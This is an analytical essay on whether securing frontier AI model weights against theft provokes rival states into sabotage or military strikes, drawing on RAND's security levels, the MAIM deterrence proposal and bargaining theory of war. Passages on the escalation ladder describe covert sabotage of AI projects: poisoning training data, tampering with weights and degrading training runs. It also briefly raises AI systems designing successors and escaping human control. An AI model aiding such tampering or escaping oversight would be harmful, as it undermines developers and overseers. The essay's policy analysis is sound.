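# Does securing frontier AI models against theft push rival states toward sabotage or attack?

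## Model weights, lead time and the ways a rival can respond

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading ones, and Chinese companies are some months behind. The US government and the developers want to stop rival states, especially China, from stealing these models. Critics argue that this could provoke sabotage or an attack. A state that can steal its competitor's models, or at least watch their development, knows that it will not fall far behind. Without that assurance, it may accept second place, or it may try to wreck the leading project through sabotage or even by bombing its data centers. Security would then give the leading developers more time but also raise the risk of war.

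### What a thief gains and still lacks

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, thousands of specialized chips adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well, and the result is a set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, puts the size of a frontier model's files at several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. The report also introduced the security scale that most of this debate uses.

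Producing those files is expensive. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computing power used for frontier training has been growing roughly fivefold a year. Salaries, failed experiments and data centers bring a leading developer's total outlay into the billions.

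Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The developer also has no control over the copy, so the thief can retrain it to remove its safeguards and use it without the developer seeing the requests.

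A state that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Generating one answer takes little compute, but using the model across an army and an industry takes data centers full of chips. For this reason Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal list of motives, doubts that a country such as Russia could ever undercut OpenAI with OpenAI's own model. The weights also reveal little about how their makers produced them. That knowledge consists of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind better models. Stolen weights give the thief a capability at once, while stolen insights improve every later model it trains, provided that it has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

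Stolen model weights also become outdated. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A thief who wants to keep up must either build the next model or steal again.

### The security levels and where developers stand

For a 2024 study, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and cataloged 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defined a security level (SL) to defend against each class.

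| Level | Operations it should stop | Rough upper limit of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million, with state resources |
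| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with decades of groundwork |

The top states can run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. Hardening, meaning security good enough that even a capable state would probably fail to steal the weights, therefore begins around SL4. SL5 is much stricter, requiring that weights outside production use be kept on a completely isolated network, that nobody approach them unsupervised, and that eight independent layers of defense protect them. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others thought no system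 could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Arguments about how a rival would react to SL5 are therefore about a level of security that no developer has reached and that some specialists consider unreachable.

Developers are still far below it. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the report and Anthropic's objection that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That objection to the method is reasonable, but Anthropic's own assessment was about as critical. According to Faisal, the company conceded in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as its own, and added that no frontier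 developer met the bar. The report also treated state attackers using novel chains of unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

Recent break-ins are consistent with this. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI's systems in September 2026. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes the effort as part of a bug-hunting program, and getting into a company's systems falls far short of stealing its weights. Still, the intruders were three people using a commercial AI model, far less capable than the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. Those attackers can also get into guarded networks. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says US officials suspect China-linked hackers of breaching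 several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use.

Public help from the US government has consisted largely of guidance and warnings. In September 2026, for example, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory that accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through public interfaces and recommends defenses. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, has said that the government should require the labs to do more, but the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds no current sign that it will.

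### Watching, copying and disrupting

Covert access is a rival's secret presence in a developer's systems or among its staff. A rival can use it to steal from a project, watch it or disrupt it, and hardening does not affect these uses equally.

A rival needs very little data to learn a good deal about what a laboratory is working on. A conversation at a conference, a glimpse of a screen or a talkative former employee can be enough. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence gathering as the gravest threat to research secrets, ahead of hacking. According to the same study, a developer might reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. Rivals could then follow the developer's research fairly easily, even though its weights would be hard to steal.

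Copying weights means moving terabytes out of the building, so a defender can concentrate on the exits. Many of the measures at SL3 and SL4 route all access to the weights through a few narrow interfaces and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Such a limit stops weight theft but still lets a spy report on the developer's work, since a useful report may be only a sentence long.

A saboteur who wants to corrupt training data or alter code has to get into the system but, unlike a thief, needs to take hardly anything out. RAND's levels do not cover this threat. The 2024 study deals only with theft, sets aside protection against tampering and outages, and leaves the poisoning of training data off its list of attacks. Some of its measures would also hamper a saboteur, especially the isolated networks, vetted suppliers and constant supervision of SL5, but none of them protects power lines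 outside the site.

The effect on a rival depends on how a developer hardens its security. Up to about SL4, a company could protect its weights from theft and still leave foreign intelligence services with a reasonable view of its progress and some means of interfering. As security approaches SL5, theft, monitoring and interference all become difficult, and the fear of provoking an attack applies mainly at that level.

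### What a shut-out rival can do

The mildest option for a state that can no longer steal weights is to accept the lag and use models a few months old. The state can also try to catch up alone by spending more on chips, electricity and researchers. Or it can copy the leader's model by distillation, which means sending it millions of questions through a public interface, as a customer would, and training its own model on the answers. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the developer sells the answers.

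Past that point, the rival acts against the leader. It can coerce the leader to slow down or share by threatening harm, such as cutting vital supplies or making a military move elsewhere. It can sabotage the project by secret or open means short of war. The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal would turn the expectation of such sabotage into a system of deterrence. Finally, the rival can launch an armed attack on data centers or the power plants that supply them.

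A government can pursue several of these options at once and need not try them in order. But anyone who claims that security provokes attack has to explain why a rival would consider the peaceful options inadequate when it still has all of them.

A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor because Israel's government feared that Iraq might one day use it to make nuclear bombs, although no Iraqi attack was imminent. A preemptive attack responds to an attack that the state striking first believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack, but the strike was preemptive if Israel believed an Egyptian attack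 was imminent.

Writers on AI often describe a strike on a data center as preemptive when they mean preventive. The distinction affects how likely such a strike is, because a state considering a preventive attack has time to wait, bargain or try something milder first. If its leaders came to believe that a newly trained system was about to disarm them, a strike would be preemptive and they would no longer have time for those alternatives.

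### How far China is behind

Lead time is how long the leading state has a capability before its rival has an equivalent one. The best public evidence on the American lead over China comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, since the strongest of these are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on a common index and found the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. The leading open model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until the next strong open release, so any single figure depends on the date.

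Other measurements of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the best open model, China's GLM-5.3, at least half a year behind. The measured lag also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

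Three months is therefore near the low end of estimates that run to seven months or more. All these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The figures are also a poor guide to how China would do without access to American models, because distilling those models has probably helped to keep the gap short.

Banerjee concludes that frontier weights are worth little extra if open models trail by a couple of months, so a gap of this size seems to give a rival little reason to steal a released model. The automation of AI research could change this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone multiply the effect of a given amount of computing power about threefold a year. Over three months, that is a factor of 3^0.25, or about 1.3. If AI systems sped up this research fivefold, a figure Banerjee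 uses for illustration, three months would contain fifteen months of progress at the old pace. The factor would then be 3^1.25, or nearly 4, and a rival three months behind would face a much stronger opponent.

The calculation assumes that progress depends on how fast researchers work, but a shortage of chips for experiments might slow it. It also leaves out compounding. In an intelligence recursion, where AI systems design their successors without human involvement, each gain could speed up the next. Rivals would most fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they could no longer resist the state that holds it.

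Under those conditions, the model most worth stealing is an unreleased one that its developer uses for its own research, because stealing it would also speed up the thief's research. Developers have tied their security plans to the same acceleration. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic's policy promised protection against state-level theft by the time AI could dramatically speed up AI progress, and Google DeepMind reserved SL4 for systems that could automate the research entirely, though neither company seemed on course to be ready. If they did keep to those plans, a rival would lose its access just as falling behind became most dangerous to it.

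## The case that better security makes attack more likely

If a state's own laboratories fail to keep up but it can still copy the leader's newest model, the failure sets it back by only a few weeks or months. Theft therefore insures the state against disappointing research, at the modest cost of employing spies and hackers.

Better security means a rival can no longer rely on theft to catch up. The leader can expect to keep whatever it builds, which makes winning more valuable and gives it more reason to hurry. Losing becomes worse for the rival, because it can expect to stay behind for as long as its own research takes. The consequences of an attack may be no worse for the rival than before, but the attack now averts a larger loss. If that loss is large enough, attacking becomes the better choice.

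In this substitution argument, a state that loses one means of limiting the leader's advantage turns to another. The argument doesn't require either government to be irrational or bent on conquest. It leads to two separate predictions, that better security speeds up the race and that it makes attack more likely, and the evidence for them differs.

### Who makes the argument

The prediction about racing appears in *Hot Take*, a short post by Jordan on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jordan compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build human-level AI could dominate all the others, so each would have a strong incentive to race. The real world lies between these extremes, and Jordan infers that each step toward better security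 makes racing more attractive.

Jordan also notes that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, even though states can probably already steal from any of the leading developers. If that risk deterred investors as much as the argument assumes, hardly anyone would be investing in these companies. Investors are probably undeterred because a developer earns its money by selling access to a model before it becomes outdated, and a foreign intelligence service with a secret copy doesn't compete for those customers. If so, removing the risk of theft should do little to increase private investment. The argument applies better to a government that wants AI for military superiority, because a rival's secret copy would reduce that superiority.

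Some specialists expect the opposite effect on the race. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, theft could erase years of technological advantage and make racing worse.

The prediction that better security makes attack more likely comes mainly from the debate over MAIM, the scheme of deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects reasons for and against expecting China to attack American AI projects. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. One reason against expecting an attack is that China might still be able to steal model weights once AI is already speeding up AI research. The United States might then never gain a large lead, and China would have no need to attack.

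Critics reverse this reasoning and argue that if theft becomes impossible, China loses one reason for restraint. It would still have the other reasons Delaney lists, which are the fear of escalation, the lack of clear red lines, and governments' current view that a missile strike on a civilian AI project is far outside normal conduct.

Wildeford and Delaney's earlier essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, similarly lists possible theft among several reasons why no state may gain a dominant lead. A reader commented that stealing weights is arguably a form of attack on the leader's project, since it narrows the gap between the two states. If that is right, theft and sabotage serve the same purpose, and it would be natural for a state to switch from one to the other.

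Delaney concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue SL5. Delaney argues that weaker security lets other states see more of a project and makes cyberattacks on it more effective, so a worried state is less likely to resort to missiles. This reasoning has little to do with theft. For people with the opposite preference, Delaney suggests hardening data centers in advance.

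Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, come closest to stating the critics' whole argument. They write that nations with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' development or stealing their best models. They make this claim in a single sentence of a longer defense of MAIM and offer no evidence about Russian policy to support it. They also warn that a secretive and heavily hardened race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation.

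Russia, unlike China, can't hope to catch up through its own companies, and Delaney agrees that this may give it more reason to attack. But Russia would also gain less from theft, because it lacks the chips to run a stolen model on a large scale. Hardening would mainly take away its ability to disrupt American projects. Russia's case therefore supports Delaney's point about sabotage better than it supports the idea of theft as insurance.

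### Why the leader's promises may not help

War is costly, so two states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The state ahead in AI could promise not to exploit its AI, and its rival could promise not to attack. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason rational governments sometimes fail to reach such settlements. A state whose power is growing can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will want better terms for itself, and no authority above the two states can hold it to its word. The other state foresees this and may decide to fight while its chances are still good.

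In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to gain great leverage over the American economy. Similarly, China could fear an American lead in AI because it expected demands over Taiwan, trade or its own political system that it could no longer refuse, even if it did not expect an American attack.

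Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before war becomes rational. Suppose that two states are bargaining over a prize worth 1. War would destroy a fraction d of the prize, and the declining state's chance of winning a war is about to fall by Δ. If both states care enough about the long run, the declining state is sure to prefer war now when

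Δ(1 − d) > d

If the declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning today and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to it. If it waits and its chance drops to 0.2, its rival could get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by fighting and will accept nothing less. That leaves 0.36 for the declining state, so it does better to fight now. If its chance drops only to 0.3, the rival can insist on 0.56, which leaves 0.44, and peace is better. The declining state does better to fight now if waiting would lower its chance of winning by more than 0.25.

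The speed of the shift matters too. Powell's general condition compares the change in power from one round of bargaining to the next with what the two states save by not fighting. If the same total change is spread over many rounds, there may be room for a peaceful settlement in each.

Theft can make the shift in power smaller and slower, because a rival that copies each new model never falls far behind. Fearon writes that the commitment problem may ease if the rising state can reliably transfer some of its new strength to the other. In classical European diplomacy, for example, states that gained territory sometimes let others take compensating gains, which reduced the incentive for preventive war. Stolen weights also compensate the rival, but without the leader's consent and less reliably, since a spy who succeeds this year may fail the next.

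*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, explains why AI could make the problem unusually severe. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that alone built superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. States that break treaties usually risk losing trade and allies, but nobody could impose such penalties on a country with that much power. According to the essay, accepting the leader's superintelligence would be far better for a rival than risking nuclear war if the leader could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone, but the leader has no obvious way to give that guarantee.

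Delaney describes an option in which the United States could design its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. Delaney suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit, and a rival would also need a way to check that the safeguard worked.

The theory shows that preventive attacks can be rational, but not that they are common. Fearon thought preventive motives probably lead to war only in combination with other causes.

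### A worked example

A simple model can show how the parts of the argument fit together. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A rival attacks when

s(1 − q)(1 − r)V > K

where

- V is the loss it would suffer by falling behind;
- q is the chance that it steals the leader's model in time to avoid that loss;
- r is the chance that it catches up alone;
- s is the chance that an attack succeeds;
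- K is the cost of the attack, including any retaliation.

The rival suffers the loss only if it fails both to steal the model and to catch up alone. If it does not attack, its expected loss is therefore (1 − q)(1 − r)V. Multiplying this by s gives the expected loss that an attack would avert.

Suppose V = 100 and r = 0.3, and the rival is considering covert sabotage with s = 0.5 and K = 25. Before hardening, its chance of stealing the model is q = 0.6. The left side is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 100 = 14, which is less than 25, so the rival waits. Hardening then cuts q to 0.1, which raises the left side to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 31.5. Sabotage is now worthwhile, although the rival is no more hostile and K is unchanged.

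This result assumes that hardening stops thieves without hindering saboteurs. If it also cuts s from 0.5 to 0.3, the left side is only 18.9 and the rival waits. With these numbers, hardening prevents sabotage if it lowers s below about 0.4. Protection against theft alone might not do that, but SL5 might. A developer that stopped at theft protection could therefore face a greater risk of sabotage than one that did nothing or one that reached SL5.

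The result changes again if the rival can also use missiles. Suppose a missile strike has a 0.8 chance of success and a cost of 60, because it could start a war. Suppose also that the rival has more to lose, with V = 150. Hardening again cuts q to 0.1 and the success rate of sabotage to 0.3, but it doesn't stop missiles.

| | Loss averted | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage before hardening | 21 | 25 | −4 |
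| Missile strike before hardening | 33.6 | 60 | −26.4 |
| Sabotage after hardening | 28.35 | 25 | 3.35 |
| Missile strike after hardening | 75.6 | 60 | 15.6 |

Before hardening, neither attack pays. Afterward both do, and the strike pays better.

This result requires the higher value of V. With V at 100, a strike after hardening would avert a loss of 50.4 at a cost of 60, so the rival would still wait. The rival prefers a strike to sabotage because hardening made sabotage less effective. Had sabotage's chance of success stayed at 0.5, it would have brought a net gain of 22.25 and the rival would have chosen it over a strike. This is the danger behind Delaney's advice against SL5. With V between about 119 and 132, a rival facing a hardened project would find a strike worthwhile but not sabotage.

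### What the results depend on

The rise from 14 to 31.5 depends on theft having been good insurance. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether it is, so the value of 0.6 for q is a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this does not prove that q is low, because a successful spy would try to leave no public record.

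A successful theft may not be enough to prevent the loss. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. If stolen weights would save the rival only half the time, hardening lowers the effective value of q from 0.3 to 0.05 instead of from 0.6 to 0.1. In the first sabotage example, the left side then rises from 24.5 to 33.25, an increase of about a third instead of more than double. Hardening matters much less in this case, partly because the rival was already close to attacking.

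The model also holds r fixed, although a rival that could no longer steal would probably spend more on its own AI. If that raised r from 0.3 to 0.45, the left side in the same example would fall from 31.5 to 24.75, just below the cost of sabotage. The critics' two predictions therefore partly offset each other, since a rival that races harder has less need to attack. More spending could raise r enough to make sabotage not worthwhile for China, but it might barely change r for Russia.

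The most uncertain quantity is V, because it depends on what foreign leaders believe. If V is below about 79, sabotage isn't worthwhile in the first example, even after hardening has cut q to 0.1. China's leaders may well see the stakes as lower than American strategists do. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington so far appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Delaney adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. Those beliefs could change quickly as AI improves, and hardening might help to change them, because a government that suddenly locked down its AI laboratories would suggest to others that it considered the laboratories' work decisive.

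K is a single number that covers everything from diplomatic protests to a small chance of nuclear war, though governments may treat a small chance of nuclear war quite differently from a large but bearable loss. The model also counts an attack as either a success or a failure, while real sabotage might only delay the leader. Delaney's threshold for a Chinese campaign is a delay of at least six months in American AI development. A delay that long would help a rival that could use the time to catch up or negotiate, but it might be of little use otherwise.

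The leader's only action in the model is to harden its security. In reality, it could offer access to its AI models, slow its own work or threaten retaliation, which would raise K. The rival could also use legal substitutes for theft, such as distillation, which could limit the damage from being shut out.

Leaving time out of the model, by contrast, makes hardening look safer than it may be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years, so a rival would probably see the change coming. In the example where full hardening cuts both q and s, the rival waits because the left side is only 18.9. But while the defenses are being built, sabotage still has its old success rate of 0.5. If the rival expects to lose the option of theft soon, it will compare sabotage now with the larger loss it faces later. The left side is then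 31.5, and the rival attacks before the work is finished to avoid the shift in power that hardening would bring.

The rival also has reasons not to attack early, however. The leader may have time to repair the damage before its AI becomes a serious threat to the rival, and the rival can keep stealing until the defenses are complete. The incentive to attack early would be strongest if the leader started tightening security late, when both governments already thought that the next few models could decide the balance of power.

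## The proposal to keep AI projects open to sabotage

Delaney's advice against SL5 rests on the broader idea that the great powers will be safer if each can disable the others' most dangerous AI projects. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts how states will respond to a rival's bid for superintelligence and recommends ways to make the outcome less dangerous.

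### Why rivals would disable a bid for dominance

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. MAD works only if enough weapons survive a first strike, and many would survive because they are on submarines or mobile launchers that an enemy cannot find. A superintelligent AI might find them, and it might also design a missile defense that could stop the few missiles left after a first strike. The state that controlled the AI could then threaten its rivals without fearing retaliation, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to act before that happens.

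They also think AI systems that design their own successors could escape human control, which would endanger every country. A rival therefore has reason to stop the leader's project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

The change could come quickly. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagines a company with about 200 researchers that starts running 100,000 copies of an AI that matches its best researcher and works 100 times as fast. Some lesser advances would not provoke sabotage. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would be dangerous in terrorists' hands but would hardly strengthen a superpower, so Hendrycks expects the superpowers to cooperate in restricting it.

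Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. Governments could leave AI development alone, which leaves everyone free to race. They could declare a moratorium, which might collapse as soon as one side cheated. Or the United States could seek a monopoly through a crash program like the Manhattan Project and then dictate terms. Fortune (2025) prominently featured the warning against this last strategy in its report on the paper. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post announcing the paper, Hendrycks predicts that rivals would wreck such a project. They could easily find its data centers, and many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries.

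Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because the means of sabotage already exist without a treaty. A frontier data center above ground has no reliable defense against modern missiles. A buried one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would still depend on power plants and on employees whom a rival could bribe or blackmail. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that American AI companies are "basically an open book". A single unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging program they use, could let a foreign agency read most of their internal discussions.

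A government that understands this would not make an obvious bid for dominance, because it would expect the bid to fail. The resulting stalemate would delay superintelligence without a signed agreement. Ordinary competition would continue, and Hendrycks gives robots, chips and drones as examples.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways that states in this standoff can interfere as a ladder. The lowest rung is spying, which lets intelligence agencies learn what a rival is building, how close it is to finishing and which parts of the project are worth attacking.

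The next step is covert sabotage. Insiders can tamper with training data, model weights or the factories that make AI chips, and hackers can degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The results of even a healthy training run are hard to predict, so the developer may blame bad luck. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

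If covert methods fail, a state can move to open cyberattacks, for example on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. These interrupt the work directly, but the victim knows that somebody has attacked it. The next step is a physical strike on the data centers themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary, since cutting off the electricity would have the same effect. The last step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI or follows the established steps of conventional and nuclear escalation.

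A figure in the paper lists stolen model weights under covert sabotage, the second rung, rather than under espionage. This makes sense if the rungs measure harm to the leader's position, because copying the weights removes much of the leader's advantage, which a spy's reports on the project would leave intact. But it also means that a developer who blocks theft rules out only one option on the second rung. The rival may still have the others, and it can try open cyberattacks before it considers missiles.

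Schmidt has described a much faster escalation. Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development* transcribes an April 2025 TED talk in which Schmidt plays a villain six months behind in a race to superintelligence. The villain tries to steal the leader's code, but the leader's security is too good. He then sends human spies, and the leader keeps them out too. Next he tries to alter the leader's model to get ahead by a day, and fails again. Schmidt then asks, "What's my next choice?" and answers, "Bomb your data center."

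This is the plainest form of the substitution argument. Schmidt added that people in nuclear-armed countries were already discussing preemption, but named none of them. The story also depends on Schmidt's villain being sure that the leader will reach superintelligence, that a six-month gap can never close, and that the leader will have the means to destroy him. He never considers bargaining or spending more on his own research. A real government would probably be less certain about all of this, which would give it more reason to stop at a lower rung.

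### Making the standoff safer

A state might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, or sabotage a harmless project because it misread the evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose several measures to keep the standoff stable.

They want governments to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that each side knows which activities would provoke which response. The activity that most needs a red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design the next generation of AIs on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival state had a huge number of AIs doing this. AI companies may be close to that point. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that their companies were close to fully automating AI research.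 The signatories called on the US government to build the capacity to set the pace of that research through international coordination.

Another proposal is for states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects. This is meant to make the standoff safer, because a state that can quietly ruin a training run has less need to bomb the data center. Hendrycks also wants the United States to improve its spying on foreign projects, since its own projects are already so exposed.

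The proposal not to fortify data centers takes its logic from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defense sites each, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors per site. A country with good defenses might believe that it could strike first and shoot down whatever its weakened enemy fired back. The enemy, fearing this, would build more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner. By staying vulnerable, each side reassured the other that it was not planning a first strike. In the same way, a state that leaves its data centers exposed shows that it is not trying to make a bid for dominance that its rivals couldn't stop.

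However, the ABM Treaty preserved each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which both hoped never to use, while MAIM preserves the ability to stop a project before it is finished. A state might use that ability often, because covert sabotage is far less dangerous for the attacker than nuclear war. A ban on fortified data centers would also be much easier to check than a limit on information security. Satellites can spot an interceptor site or the excavation for a huge underground data center, but they can't show whether a company has moved its weights to an isolated network.

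Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large data centers far from cities. During the Cold War, American planners developed a policy of city avoidance, which meant aiming at military targets and sparing cities where possible. A remote data center with its own power plant would let an attacker cut power to the AI project without cutting it to a city's hospitals and homes.

Finally, states should separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, so that nobody attacks a data center that only answers customers' questions. But the same chips can do both kinds of work, and a data center looks much the same from outside either way. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so they don't have to rely on spying alone.

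Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to be temporary and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with better verification. States might then develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision, with an agreement on how to share the benefits.

### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues do want AI companies to improve their security against well-funded terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders who might leak a model. But they advise against trying to stop a superpower's top-priority operations, for three reasons.

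One is time, because defenses of that quality would take many years to build. Hendrycks points out that they would have to cover the phones of senior staff as well as the company's own systems. Another is the loss of talent. Hendrycks told Frazier that a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing could pressure through their families even if none of them is a spy now. A company that took the threat seriously would have to dismiss them, require security clearances for everyone else and perhaps move the work to a guarded site. Hendrycks thinks this would ruin American competitiveness.

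The last reason is the risk of escalation. A rival that can see into a project can judge how dangerous it is and choose a limited response. If the rival can no longer see in, it has to guess, and it may assume the worst. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a state kept hardening its project and dismissed both warnings and demands for transparency, others would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps".

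That argument would make hardening more provocative than it is today, so some of the danger in superpower-proof security would come from MAIM itself. If a company adopted SL5 only to prevent theft of its product, a foreign government that had never heard of MAIM might not be concerned, but one that had adopted the doctrine would be inclined to see preparation for a bid for dominance.

The advice also calls for more security than it seems to. Hendrycks recommends aiming for SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale of security levels and considers SL5 much less urgent. SL4 would stop most Chinese attempts to steal a developer's weights, and the leading American companies have not yet reached it. They could therefore tighten their security a good deal before Hendrycks and colleagues would tell them to stop.

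Hendrycks and colleagues think a company that publishes its model's weights may pose a greater threat than a superpower that steals them. Other states can deter a superpower by threatening retaliation, and the superpower does not want terrorists to get the model. Publishing the weights gives the model to everyone, including people whom such threats would not deter, and the developer cannot take it back.

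Schmidt said in the TED talk that open models were not yet a national or global danger but might become one. He expected China to lead in releasing them, and it now does. Terrorists who wanted a near-frontier model could wait a few months and download one, however well American companies guarded their own. This supports the priority Hendrycks and colleagues give to nonproliferation, but it also shows how little American companies can achieve alone.

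### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM combines the descriptive claim that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to gain dominance through AI with a normative claim about the safest response. That response is to keep AI projects visible and open to disruption, with agreed rules for when and how to disrupt them.

A person can accept either the prediction or the proposal without the other. A government that believed the prediction might instead fortify its data centers before anyone could attack them. Someone who doubted that China would ever attack an American data center might still want both countries to threaten such attacks to slow AI down.

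Readers have disagreed about which claim matters most. Delaney treats the paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals, and examines the grounds for that forecast. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, treats it as a proposal for a deterrence regime and asks what changes would make the regime work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, calls the paper "a call to action" and urges policymakers to act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say they are not advocating attacks.

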